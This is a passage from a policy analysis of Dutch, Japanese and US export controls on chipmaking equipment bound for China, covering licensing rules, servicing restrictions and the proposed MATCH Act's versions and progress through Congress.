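| Cleaning | 3 | Tools that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Tools that remove voids from thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Inspection of EUV masks |

Japanese exporters can use bulk licences with a simplified procedure for 42 destinations, which are most of the Wassenaar members plus Taiwan and Singapore. They need an individual licence for each sale to the other 160 or so, including China, and METI will refuse one if it suspects the tool may end up in military use. The rules also cover software designed for the listed tools, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

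Unlike the United States, Japan has no rule that covers every tool going to an advanced factory, so an etcher that did not match one of the three descriptions needed no licence, even for SMIC's best production line. Japan's list also omitted mask writers and ordinary photoresist machines. Japan did not forbid its companies to repair machines already in China.

### The Dutch line at 1.5 nanometres

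The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. She wrote that national and international security required control of the technology "as soon as possible" (Bloomberg, 2023). The order appeared on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. Besides lithography, it covered three kinds of deposition tool, so it affected the Dutch company ASM International as well as ASML. It also covered pellicles, the thin protective films for EUV masks, and the equipment for making them. Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023) gives the full list in English.

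The text in the government gazette, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), sets two tests for a DUV machine. The first is a resolution of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with a version of the Rayleigh criterion:

MRF = K × λ / NA

The order officially measures resolution by minimum resolvable feature size (MRF), which is the wavelength of a machine's light multiplied by a constant, K, and divided by the numerical aperture (NA) of its lens. The order sets K at 0.25, which gives an immersion machine with 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35 an MRF of about 36 nanometres. This is below the 45-nanometre limit, so the machine is controlled. The Wassenaar list had the same limit but set K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres for the same machine and leaves it uncontrolled. The Dutch government thus brought immersion lithography under control largely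 by changing K. Machines without water between lens and wafer remain uncontrolled because their NA cannot exceed 1, so their MRF cannot fall below 48 nanometres.

The second test is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed. The limit was 1.50 nanometres, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but not older ones, including the NXT:1980Di. Overlay is a sensible measure because multiple patterning depends on it, but a factory can still make advanced chips with a somewhat less accurate machine if it accepts more waste.

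ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it expected no material effect on its finances. The Dutch government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards. Washington was reportedly dissatisfied, according to *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips.

### Security grounds and no named country

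Neither government named China. The Dutch government called its order "country-neutral" and said that the country's unique position in the field gave it an extra responsibility (Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023)). According to the order's explanatory note, the machines can produce chips for advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, so officials need to check the buyer and the intended use before export. Japan's minister presented the 23 items as a complement to the Wassenaar Arrangement. METI
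 gives the purposes of its export controls in equally general terms, such as preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the excessive accumulation of conventional arms (METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025)).

Fear of retaliation was one reason for this language, and domestic law was another. Changing the Wassenaar list would have required the consent of Russia, which had made clear that it would veto any change. New EU-wide prohibitions would have required unanimity. The remaining option was national law. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights, and a Dutch decree gives this power to the trade minister. The minister could therefore act by ministerial order without a vote in parliament, where the governing coalition had only a thin majority. ASML had expected the government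 to need new legislation. CSIS correctly predicted that it would not, but expected the Dutch to use a different article, which covers goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

METI had a similar power under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and could add the 23 items by ministerial ordinance. Japan, like the Netherlands, can therefore control items that are not on the Wassenaar list. Further controls on DUV machines would also not need the lengthy legislative work that CSIS expected in 2026. Both governments have repeatedly added controls by executive order since 2023.

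Dutch and Japanese laws do, however, favour controls based on the machine rather than the destination. A minister who justifies a rule by what a machine can do will naturally list the machines and require a licence to export them anywhere. The treatment of China then depends on licensing practice, which the minister can change without announcing it. CSIS pointed out that the Netherlands could move from case-by-case decisions to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. Outsiders can therefore compare the lists in detail but only partly judge how strictly the governments apply them.

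The neutral wording probably did not protect either country. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order appeared and twenty days before Japan's rules took effect, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Mayer Brown thought the Chinese measure might be related to the Dutch one. The timing suggests a connection, but China also had reasons to respond to the United States.

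### Washington reaches for the older machines

The largest gap in the Dutch order was its omission of the NXT:1980Di and similar models. In October 2023 BIS extended US controls to them through the zero de minimis limit for machines going to advanced logic factories. ASML then needed an American licence to ship these machines from Veldhoven to such factories, even though the Dutch government let it sell them freely. Paul van Gerven (2024), in *Reuters*, an article for Bits&Chips, attributes this extension to the FDPR, but BIS used the de minimis rule.

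The rule's zero limit did not apply to countries that controlled such machines themselves, so the Dutch government could regain the power to decide on ASML's exports by introducing its own licence requirement.

ASML kept shipping its newer immersion machines to China under Dutch licences until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024 it announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of those models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers, and press reports said Washington had asked for it. The 2023 order allows the minister to withdraw a licence for foreign and security policy reasons, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

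### Servicing and the threat of July 2024

In April 2024 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, was also pressing the Dutch government to order its companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese factories had bought before the controls (Fortune, 2024). According to Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China*, he travelled to Japan to try to widen the 2023 understanding. Washington wanted ASML and Tokyo Electron to face the same limits on repairs as their American competitors.

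On 17 July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the administration had begun to threaten the Dutch and Japanese governments, telling them it was considering using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. The same day, ASML reported that nearly half of its second-quarter revenue had come from China (Bloomberg Law's *ASML's China Sales Surge Highlights Risk of Tighter US Curbs* (2024)). Van Gerven identified servicing as the main American concern.

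In November, Fortune (2024) described the warning as a "hardball" negotiating tactic. Washington hoped the allies would write their own restrictions to avoid American ones, but Japan and the Netherlands regarded the plan as draconian overreach. American toolmakers had argued for months against further restrictions that would bind only them.

The threat was in doubt two weeks later, on 31 July, when two sources told Reuters that the planned rule would exempt shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Shares in ASML and Tokyo Electron jumped (RTÉ). Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported that the plans could still change. They did change in one respect, as South Korea was not on the list of exempt countries in December.

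The allies were also under pressure from China. In early September, China was threatening to retaliate if Japan tightened its controls, while the Dutch government was reportedly planning some limits on servicing (Fortune, 2024).

### The Hague takes back the older machines

On 6 September 2024 the new Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, extended the licence requirement to immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, including the NXT:1980Di. The order took effect on 7 September, though the American regulations count the Dutch control from 9 September. Klever said she had acted "for reasons of security" and stressed that officials would judge each application separately and that this was "not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024)).

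The main change for ASML was that it now had to apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The company told the Dutch magazine Computable that it considered the change mostly administrative and expected no effect on its revenue. But the Dutch order covers more sales than the American rule it replaced, because it applies to every buyer outside the EU, whereas BIS had claimed jurisdiction over the older machines only when they were going to advanced logic factories. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) predicted nine applications at first and five a year after that.

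The order also restricted servicing, though much less than Washington had asked. It covers specially designed parts for the machines, and software and know-how for their "use", which in EU export law includes maintenance and repair. ASML therefore needs a licence to send these items from the Netherlands, even for a scanner installed in a Chinese factory years ago. The list does not include work by engineers who are already in China and have the parts they need.

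### Exclusion in exchange for alignment

When BIS published its chip-tool versions of the FDPR on 2 December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memorandum from the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, describes the exemption as part of an exchange in which the Dutch and Japanese governments were expected to announce related controls of their own within weeks. No government published such a bargain, but the sequence of events is consistent with one.

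Klever signed a further Dutch order on 13 January 2025, six weeks after the American rule, and it took effect on 1 April. The explanatory note says that it reflects the latest technical insights and does not mention the United States. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) lists the additions:

- several kinds of deposition tool, including machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, and two kinds of cleaning tool;
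- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller, and certain systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres;
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks;
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1 per cent.

The licence requirement for upgrades matters because China already owns many immersion scanners. A factory that cannot buy another scanner could get more wafers by upgrading the ones it has, but such an upgrade now needs a licence even if the gain is very small.

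A week after the order appeared, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, told Bloomberg that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from President Trump. He also said the two countries were aligned on China (Bloomberg Government's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025)).

Japan published a proposal in January 2025. CSIS's translation, *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025), shows that it covered testing and measurement equipment, design software and materials. The final rules took effect on 28 May. They added tools including mask writers and nanoimprint lithography machines, which stamp a pattern instead of projecting it. The press counted 21 new items, but Hamamoto did not find that figure in METI's documents. Japan also added 42 Chinese companies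 to its list of organisations of concern, and China protested (Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*).

Both allies expanded their lists within six months of the exclusion. Neither banned servicing or adopted the American rule that covers nearly every tool going to an advanced factory.

### Additions since the exchange

Later changes have been smaller. On 15 November 2025 the EU added the newer immersion machines, with an overlay of up to 1.50 nanometres, to its common control list, along with the three original kinds of deposition tool and EUV pellicles. The older immersion machines and most of the 2025 additions remain under national control only (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). The Dutch government still decides on ASML's licences under both EU and national controls.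 In 2023 Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, had recommended moving controls to the European level to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation.

In October 2025 Japan revised its catch-all controls, which apply to goods not on any list. Exporters of six categories of goods, including chips and inspection equipment, must now check the end user and intended use when selling to countries such as China. METI attributed the change to the growing risk that ordinary technology ends up in military use (METI). The list of organisations of concern grew to 835. Since February 2026 Japan has also controlled equipment containing certain programmable chips.

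These steps have not satisfied Congress. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, urged the State Department to act on DUV machines that ASML planned to ship to China that autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026). By June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice to discuss the MATCH Act (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

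### The three regimes side by side

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The most advanced tools; nearly all tools for advanced factories | EUV; immersion DUV with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm; listed deposition, cleaning and inspection tools | The 23 kinds of 2023; mask writers, nanoimprint and further inspection tools since 2025 |
| Destination or buyer | All of China for the most advanced tools; advanced factories and listed companies for the rest | Any buyer outside the EU | Any buyer abroad; end-user checks for some unlisted goods |
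| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories; case by case for those owned by companies from trusted countries | Case by case | Bulk licences for 42 destinations; individual licences for China, refused if military diversion is a concern |
| Servicing | American companies and most US persons need a licence at advanced factories | Licence for specially designed parts, software and know-how; no general ban on repair work | Licence for listed software and technology; no general ban on repair work |

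On paper, the Dutch rule for older immersion machines is broader in one respect than the American and Japanese rules. A Chinese factory that makes simple chips for washing machines can buy an NXT:1980Di only if the Dutch government grants a licence, even though the American rules would not restrict that sale. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so the Dutch government is presumably granting many of these licences.

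The gap is clearest for tools that no allied list covers. Suppose SMIC wants an ordinary etcher for a factory that makes 14-nanometre chips. Lam needs an American licence, which BIS will almost certainly refuse. Tokyo Electron needs a Japanese licence only if the etcher matches a description on the list, the company knows of a weapons-related use, or METI has warned it. Etchers are not among the six categories that require the new end-user checks. Because the etcher ships from Japan, the American exclusion also applies, and Tokyo Electron can deliver it and send engineers to install it.

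## The case for compelling allies

Supporters of compulsion think persuasion has been tried for long enough. American officials have pressed the Dutch government to restrict exports of chipmaking tools since 2018 and the Japanese government since 2022, and the allied controls still have gaps. Supporters favor the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allied governments a few months to match American controls and then apply American law to companies from any country that had not done so.

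Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, lead the Senate version. Jim Risch, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, co-sponsor it. Advocates outside Congress include the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the lobbying group FDD Action, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

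### The gaps that talks have left

One complaint is that allies acted late. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) puts the delay between the American controls of October 2022 and the allied controls of 2023 at nine to eleven months, during which Chinese factories could stockpile tools. Another complaint is that the allied controls are less strict, since neither ally has adopted BIS's presumption that it will refuse licences for advanced Chinese factories. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's chief economist, accuses foreign suppliers of using these gaps to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment", in a statement included in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

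This slightly understates what the talks have achieved, since both allies have expanded their control lists more than once. But the record backs the supporters on servicing, because neither ally has adopted the ban Washington wanted.

Ricketts also objects that American controls target particular companies, and that China gets around them with front companies. A new firm that is not on the Entity List orders the machine and passes it on. Under a countrywide control, the buyer's identity would not matter, because no one in China could buy the machine.

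The objection is partly out of date. The October 2022 rules already included countrywide controls on 11 kinds of tool, and since January 2025 the footnote 5 rule has applied to every advanced logic or DRAM factory in China, listed or not. A stronger objection is that, for most tools, the American rules still depend on what the buyer's factory makes. BIS officials cannot enter a Chinese factory to check, and a factory that makes simple chips today can try to make advanced ones next year with the same immersion scanner.

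### A level playing field

US rules keep American toolmakers out of factories that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can serve. "This status quo puts American companies last," Ricketts says. Supporters of compelling allies see the difference as unfair, and as self-defeating when a competitor makes the sale instead.

McGuire notes that chip tools are the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one. The ranking shows how much the allies have at stake, and also that American toolmakers still do a great deal of business in China. The American companies are at a disadvantage mainly in selling to advanced factories and listed companies.

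Fairness alone does not justify restricting allied companies, because Washington could also treat the companies equally by letting Lam sell to SMIC again. The sponsors therefore also need to argue that such sales are dangerous. The bill would not return any lost business either. If Japan matched the American ban, a Chinese factory could not buy etchers from Lam or Tokyo Electron, and Lam's only gain would be that its competitor no longer earned the money.

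American companies could lose sales, because the bill orders BIS to apply countrywide controls to American chokepoint tools as well, including some that Chinese factories can now buy to make ordinary chips. The overall effect on American toolmakers would depend on how many tools are on the chokepoint list.

### Machines that still need their makers

A ban on sales affects only future machines, and China already has hundreds of immersion scanners. Such a ban can slow the growth of China's chip output, but supporters also want to end servicing because that might reduce current output. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026) argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet of DUV machines obsolete within a few years, and that no other policy could do this. Experts disagree about whether Chinese factories would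 stop.

It also explains why they think the present American rules are not enough, since the restrictions on US persons do not stop ASML's engineers.

Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, adds that servicing by allied and American companies is speeding up China's work on its own immersion machines, which are not yet ready for production. But Chiu thinks existing US export rules offer a response. BIS could do much of what the bill would require without a new law, for instance by removing the Netherlands and Japan from its list of 33 excluded countries. The case for legislation therefore depends on the belief that BIS will not act unless a law forces it to.

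### What an ally's anger would buy

The sponsors want to preserve the American lead in AI. McGuire says advanced chips are one of the few things that China struggles to manufacture, and that it cannot make them without American and allied equipment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 per cent. The foundation expects the gap to widen, because Chinese companies control only about 5 per cent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years. It estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors in 2026, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the production of American-designed chips after adjusting for quality.

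These numbers could also support the opposite conclusion. If Huawei makes less than 1 per cent as much, the present controls seem to be working, and there is little need to confront allies. The foundation responds that the danger lies in the future, because controls on finished chips hold China back only until it can make enough of its own, and its access to chipmaking tools determines when that will be. It cites SMIC's progress towards more advanced chips and the rapid growth of the Chinese memory maker CXMT in high-bandwidth memory.

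The Dutch government insists that each country should decide on its own export controls. ChinaTalk expects the anger over US compulsion to be bearable, because the alliance has survived American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, and because a ban on tool sales would hurt particular companies without endangering anyone's national security. It adds that the two governments have already accepted extraterritorial controls in principle by letting Washington use the FDPR against smuggling through third countries. This last point is weak, because a government may tolerate a rule that exempts its own exports but resist one that targets them.

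### Why put the threat into law

In July 2024 the United States threatened to use the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron, but it later exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a deadline in law would make the threat credible, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to carry it out.

A small calculation shows why credibility matters so much here. Suppose that matching American controls would cost an ally an amount M in lost sales. If Washington imposed the controls instead, the ally would lose the same sales and also the power to decide on its own companies' licences, which it values at s. If the ally believes that Washington will act with probability p, it should match voluntarily only when

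M < p × (M + s), or p > M / (M + s)

If M is 10 and s is 2, p has to be above 83 per cent for the ally to move first. The ally loses the sales whether it moves first or is forced to act, so moving first saves it only s, and a threat it only half believes will not persuade it. The calculation leaves out punishment by China. If Beijing would punish a government for restrictions it chose but not for those Washington forced on it, and the loss from that punishment would exceed s, the ally does better to wait, even if Washington is certain to carry out its threat.

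The closest precedent dates from October 2023, when the United States claimed jurisdiction over ASML's older immersion machines. The Dutch government ended that claim eleven months later by introducing its own licence requirement. The MATCH Act would require more of an ally, which would also have to refuse the licences.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

The first U.S. House text, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets a series of deadlines that run from the day the bill becomes law.

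Within 60 days, BIS and the State Department must send Congress a list of chokepoint tools and a list of Chinese facilities. A tool or component belongs on the first list if no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in high volume. These countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and the State Department can add others that are under an American arms embargo. The text puts some tools on the list itself:

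- every immersion DUV machine, however inaccurate its overlay;
- cryogenic etchers, which work at very low temperatures;
- machines that deposit cobalt;
- tools that etch and fill vertical connections through a chip, which stacked memory needs;
- any chip tool, material or software that already needs a licence for every buyer in one of these countries.

BIS would have to block sales of these chipmaking tools to any buyer in China except existing factories owned by non-Chinese companies, such as Samsung and SK Hynix.

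The second list covers every facility of SMIC, CXMT, the storage-memory maker YMTC, Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, and all other advanced factories in China except those same foreign-owned ones. It also covers China's own toolmakers, so allied companies could not sell them parts for machines meant to replace imported ones. The ban on sales to these facilities would cover any item that is or can be made subject to the EAR, including anything that contains a chip made with American technology. Read literally, that could stop a Japanese company from selling SMIC an air-conditioning unit.

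American diplomats must start talks with the allies immediately and, after 90 days, brief Congress on progress and on what incentives might help. The allies are all countries outside the group of concern that make chokepoint tools or their components. Germany would probably count too, because Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners there.

On day 150, BIS and the State Department must either certify that every ally has matched the controls or tell Congress which have not. An ally can use different legal means if they have "the same practical effect". The two agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the Defense and Energy Departments agree and the ally is taking concrete steps that outsiders can verify.

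If an ally still has not matched the controls, the bill requires BIS to apply American controls to the ally's exports. The bill covers a foreign-made machine if it contains any controlled American content (a de minimis threshold of zero) or meets the broad tests of the FDPR. BIS already claims jurisdiction over most of these machines on similar grounds, so the main change would be that it could no longer exempt the ally's exporters from needing an American licence. The bill also lets BIS act indirectly by restricting what foreign companies may do with essential American components. For instance, BIS could let Cymer ship light sources to Veldhoven only for scanners that ASML will not sell to China.

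The bill goes well beyond present law on servicing. The FDPR covers machines and parts, but the bill would require an American licence for all work on a machine in a listed facility, whatever the engineer's nationality, and would require BIS to refuse that licence. This work would include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on good maintenance practice.

If an ally adopts its own controls, BIS may lift the American controls on that ally's companies, but it must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules. The act expires five years after it becomes law.

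The bill would block two kinds of sale that are legal today. A Chinese factory that makes chips for washing machines could no longer buy an NXT:1980Di under a Dutch licence, because the ban on immersion machines covers all of China. The Japanese government would have to refuse the sale of an ordinary Japanese etcher to SMIC for its 14-nanometre line, and BIS would prohibit the sale if Japan did not.

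The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline is tight. After the three governments reached their understanding in January 2023, Japan's rules took 177 days to come into force and the Dutch rules took 217. After the American rule of December 2024, Japan again took 177 days, though the Dutch needed only 120. The act's 150 days would also have to include the negotiations, so Japan and the Netherlands would probably need the 90-day extension even if they agreed quickly.

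### How the versions differ

Baumgartner rewrote much of the bill in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session of 22 April. Ricketts formally introduced the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 April. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The last column of the table gives the defence bill's terms as Faisal (2026) reported them on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

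| | House, as introduced | House substitute | Senate | Defence bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of chokepoint tools | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days | 150 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days | Not reported |
| Exports to listed facilities | Refusal | Presumption of refusal | Refusal | Not reported |
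| Servicing at listed facilities | Refusal | Licence required | Refusal | Licence required |
| Huawei and Hua Hong named | Yes | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None | Not reported |

The House and Senate versions differ on what triggers the American controls, although ChinaTalk describes them as identical in substance and different mainly in tone. The Senate text is friendlier. It describes an agreement, encouraged with "positive incentives", as the best and most sustainable path to alignment.

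Both House texts require BIS to extend its controls unless the agencies certify that every ally has complied. Under the Senate text, BIS acts against a country only after the agencies certify that it has not complied, that diplomatic efforts have been exhausted and have failed, and that more delay would materially harm national security. An administration that sent no certification would break the law under either version, but only the House texts would still require BIS to impose the controls. The controls in the Senate text are therefore less automatic than supporters suggest when they speak of a credible commitment.

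The Senate text defines more precisely when a tool stops being a chokepoint. A Chinese tool is comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would be as willing to use it as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. Those countries must also produce enough of it to meet 75 per cent of their own demand. The House texts leave both judgements to the agencies.

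Baumgartner's substitute gives the allies more time and softer terms, but it closes some loopholes. An ally would lose its release even if it weakened its controls only through licensing practice, without changing any published rule. To keep the playing field level, the substitute also bars any extension that would harm the technological leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. It directs BIS to send letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

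### From a servicing ban to a servicing licence

Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing ban, so a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. The article appeared on a Pakistani technology site, and as of 4 December Congress had not released the defence bill text needed to confirm it. The report is plausible because Baumgartner's substitute made the same change in April. But the 150-day deadline matches the Senate bill and the original House text, so the negotiators may have combined the Senate's schedule with the House's terms on servicing.

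The change matters a great deal for the argument about installed machines. If BIS refused nearly every application, a licence requirement would work like a ban. If BIS approved routine maintenance, the scanners would keep running, and the bill would lose most of the effect FDD Action hopes for. The substitute is not entirely clear on which should happen. Its instruction that agencies review servicing applications under "the same standard" directly follows a paragraph that sets a presumption of refusal for exports. This could mean that the presumption also applies to servicing, or only that American and allied officials should treat applications alike.

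### Would the controls be permanent?

ChinaTalk writes that the act would make the controls permanent and that no future president could reverse them alone. This fits the Senate bill, which has no expiry date, but not either House text. If a House text became law in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031. It would bind Trump for the rest of his term and the next president for almost three years, after which BIS could loosen the rules.

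The controls would not necessarily end on that date. BIS would have put them into its ordinary regulations, which its own statute also authorises, so they would probably stay in force until someone repealed them. But a Chinese chipmaker or a Dutch minister who expected Washington to change its policy would know when the change could come. The act's supporters want to show lasting resolve, so the choice between the House and Senate texts on this point matters, but the December reports do not mention it.

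### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, with 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors listed (American Institute of Physics, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In July the managers of the Senate's defence bill planned to add it to their package of amendments, along with two companion bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The defence bill is attractive because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

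Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says this was the first time he had signalled his support. His committee handles export controls in the Senate, and Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the final defence bill, which both chambers still have to pass and the president has to sign.

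Neither Faisal nor Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports any statement by President Trump on the MATCH Act. In 2025 the White House backed the chip designer Nvidia's effort to remove a different chip measure from that year's defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the current bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass, but no separate figure for the MATCH Act.

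### Tying the president's hands

Presidents have usually set export controls through BIS, a Commerce Department bureau that can change a rule without a vote in Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* presents the MATCH Act as an attempt to take that freedom away. Critics can reasonably worry that this would leave a president with less to offer when negotiating with China or an ally.

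Some supporters back the MATCH Act largely because it would remove that freedom. The Trump administration has considered loosening chip controls and has had repeated disputes over selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 processors to China. Senator Andy Kim wants Congress to show the world "that our export controls are enduring" (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). If the law forbids the sale of chip tools, Chinese negotiators cannot ask for them in exchange for something else.

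ChinaTalk adds that limits set by Congress can help a negotiator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thanked Congress for another law, the COINS Act, because it let him tell his Chinese counterparts that he was "happy to refer things to the Hill". The newsletter also compares the bill to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which continued American arms sales to Taiwan after President Carter withdrew recognition of its government, and so kept the sales from becoming a bargaining chip with Beijing.

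ChinaTalk's other precedent, the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, is less encouraging. It denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, against the wishes of an administration that wanted better relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union abandoned its 1972 trade agreement with the United States within weeks of the amendment becoming law, although ChinaTalk says the backlash was minimal because the measure came from Congress. China might respond to a law from Congress just as it would to an order from the president, and ChinaTalk concedes that China could restrict rare earths in either case.

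The act would also leave much discretion to the administration, whose officials would negotiate with allies, choose most of the tools on the list, judge whether an ally's controls had the same practical effect, and decide how hard to enforce the rules. If the final text requires only a licence for servicing, Trump could still offer China lenient treatment of ASML's applications in return for a concession on something else.

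## The case for agreement between sovereign allies

The Dutch government accepts export controls. It has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and has introduced three rounds of new licence requirements since 2023. It objects to the MATCH Act because the act would set an American deadline for changing Dutch policy and, if the Netherlands missed it, replace Dutch decisions with American ones. The European Commission and analysts at think tanks such as CSIS share this objection. They want the allies to negotiate how far the controls go.

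In 2024 the Japanese and Dutch governments both regarded the American plan to use the FDPR against allied toolmakers as overreach. In 2026 Japan has been quieter, and the public protest has come mainly from The Hague and Brussels. Japan relies on American forces for its defence and fears Chinese retaliation, so it has good reasons to object in private.

### Who answers for national security

In written answers to members of parliament in 2026, the Dutch government said that each country ultimately decides which export controls its own security requires, and that the Netherlands seeks agreement with as many countries as possible. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

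The case for agreement is partly about accountability. A Dutch minister who refuses ASML a licence has to defend the decision in the Dutch parliament. If BIS refused the licence, Dutch workers and taxpayers would still bear the consequences, including any Chinese retaliation, but they could not vote out the officials responsible.

The weakness of the argument is that Dutch export licences also affect other countries. If a Dutch lithography scanner helps China build better weapons, American forces may have to face them, and those forces also protect the Netherlands through NATO. The Dutch government has the sovereign right to decide which licences to grant, but it still has to show that its decisions are right.

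The allies may also disagree about what the controls are for. The first goal of the Dutch policy of March 2023, published in English by WorldECR (2023), was to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as military ones. Washington also wants to hold back Chinese AI in general. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Reiners (2026) argues that European governments do not share that aim and that Europe benefits when Chinese developers compete with closed American models. If so, better diplomacy could produce an agreement on military uses fairly easily, but perhaps not one as strict as Congress wants.

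### Controls that governments believe in

"Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction," Sjoerdsma said in Washington in June, according to NL Times. Enforcement is a practical reason to think so. Dutch customs officers can stop a crate at the airport and Dutch investigators can search an office in Veldhoven, but BIS can do neither without Dutch consent. Dutch officials also have no duty to enforce a licence requirement that exists only in American law.

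The advantage is probably largest for small parts dealers and brokers, which have less to fear from BIS than ASML does.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, says that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage" (Euronews, *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*, 2026). In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China, which ASML denied. But even if Šefčovič is right about smuggling, Congress is mostly complaining about sales and repairs that the looser Dutch rules allow, and good enforcement of those rules would not stop them.

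### Tools that cannot make AI chips

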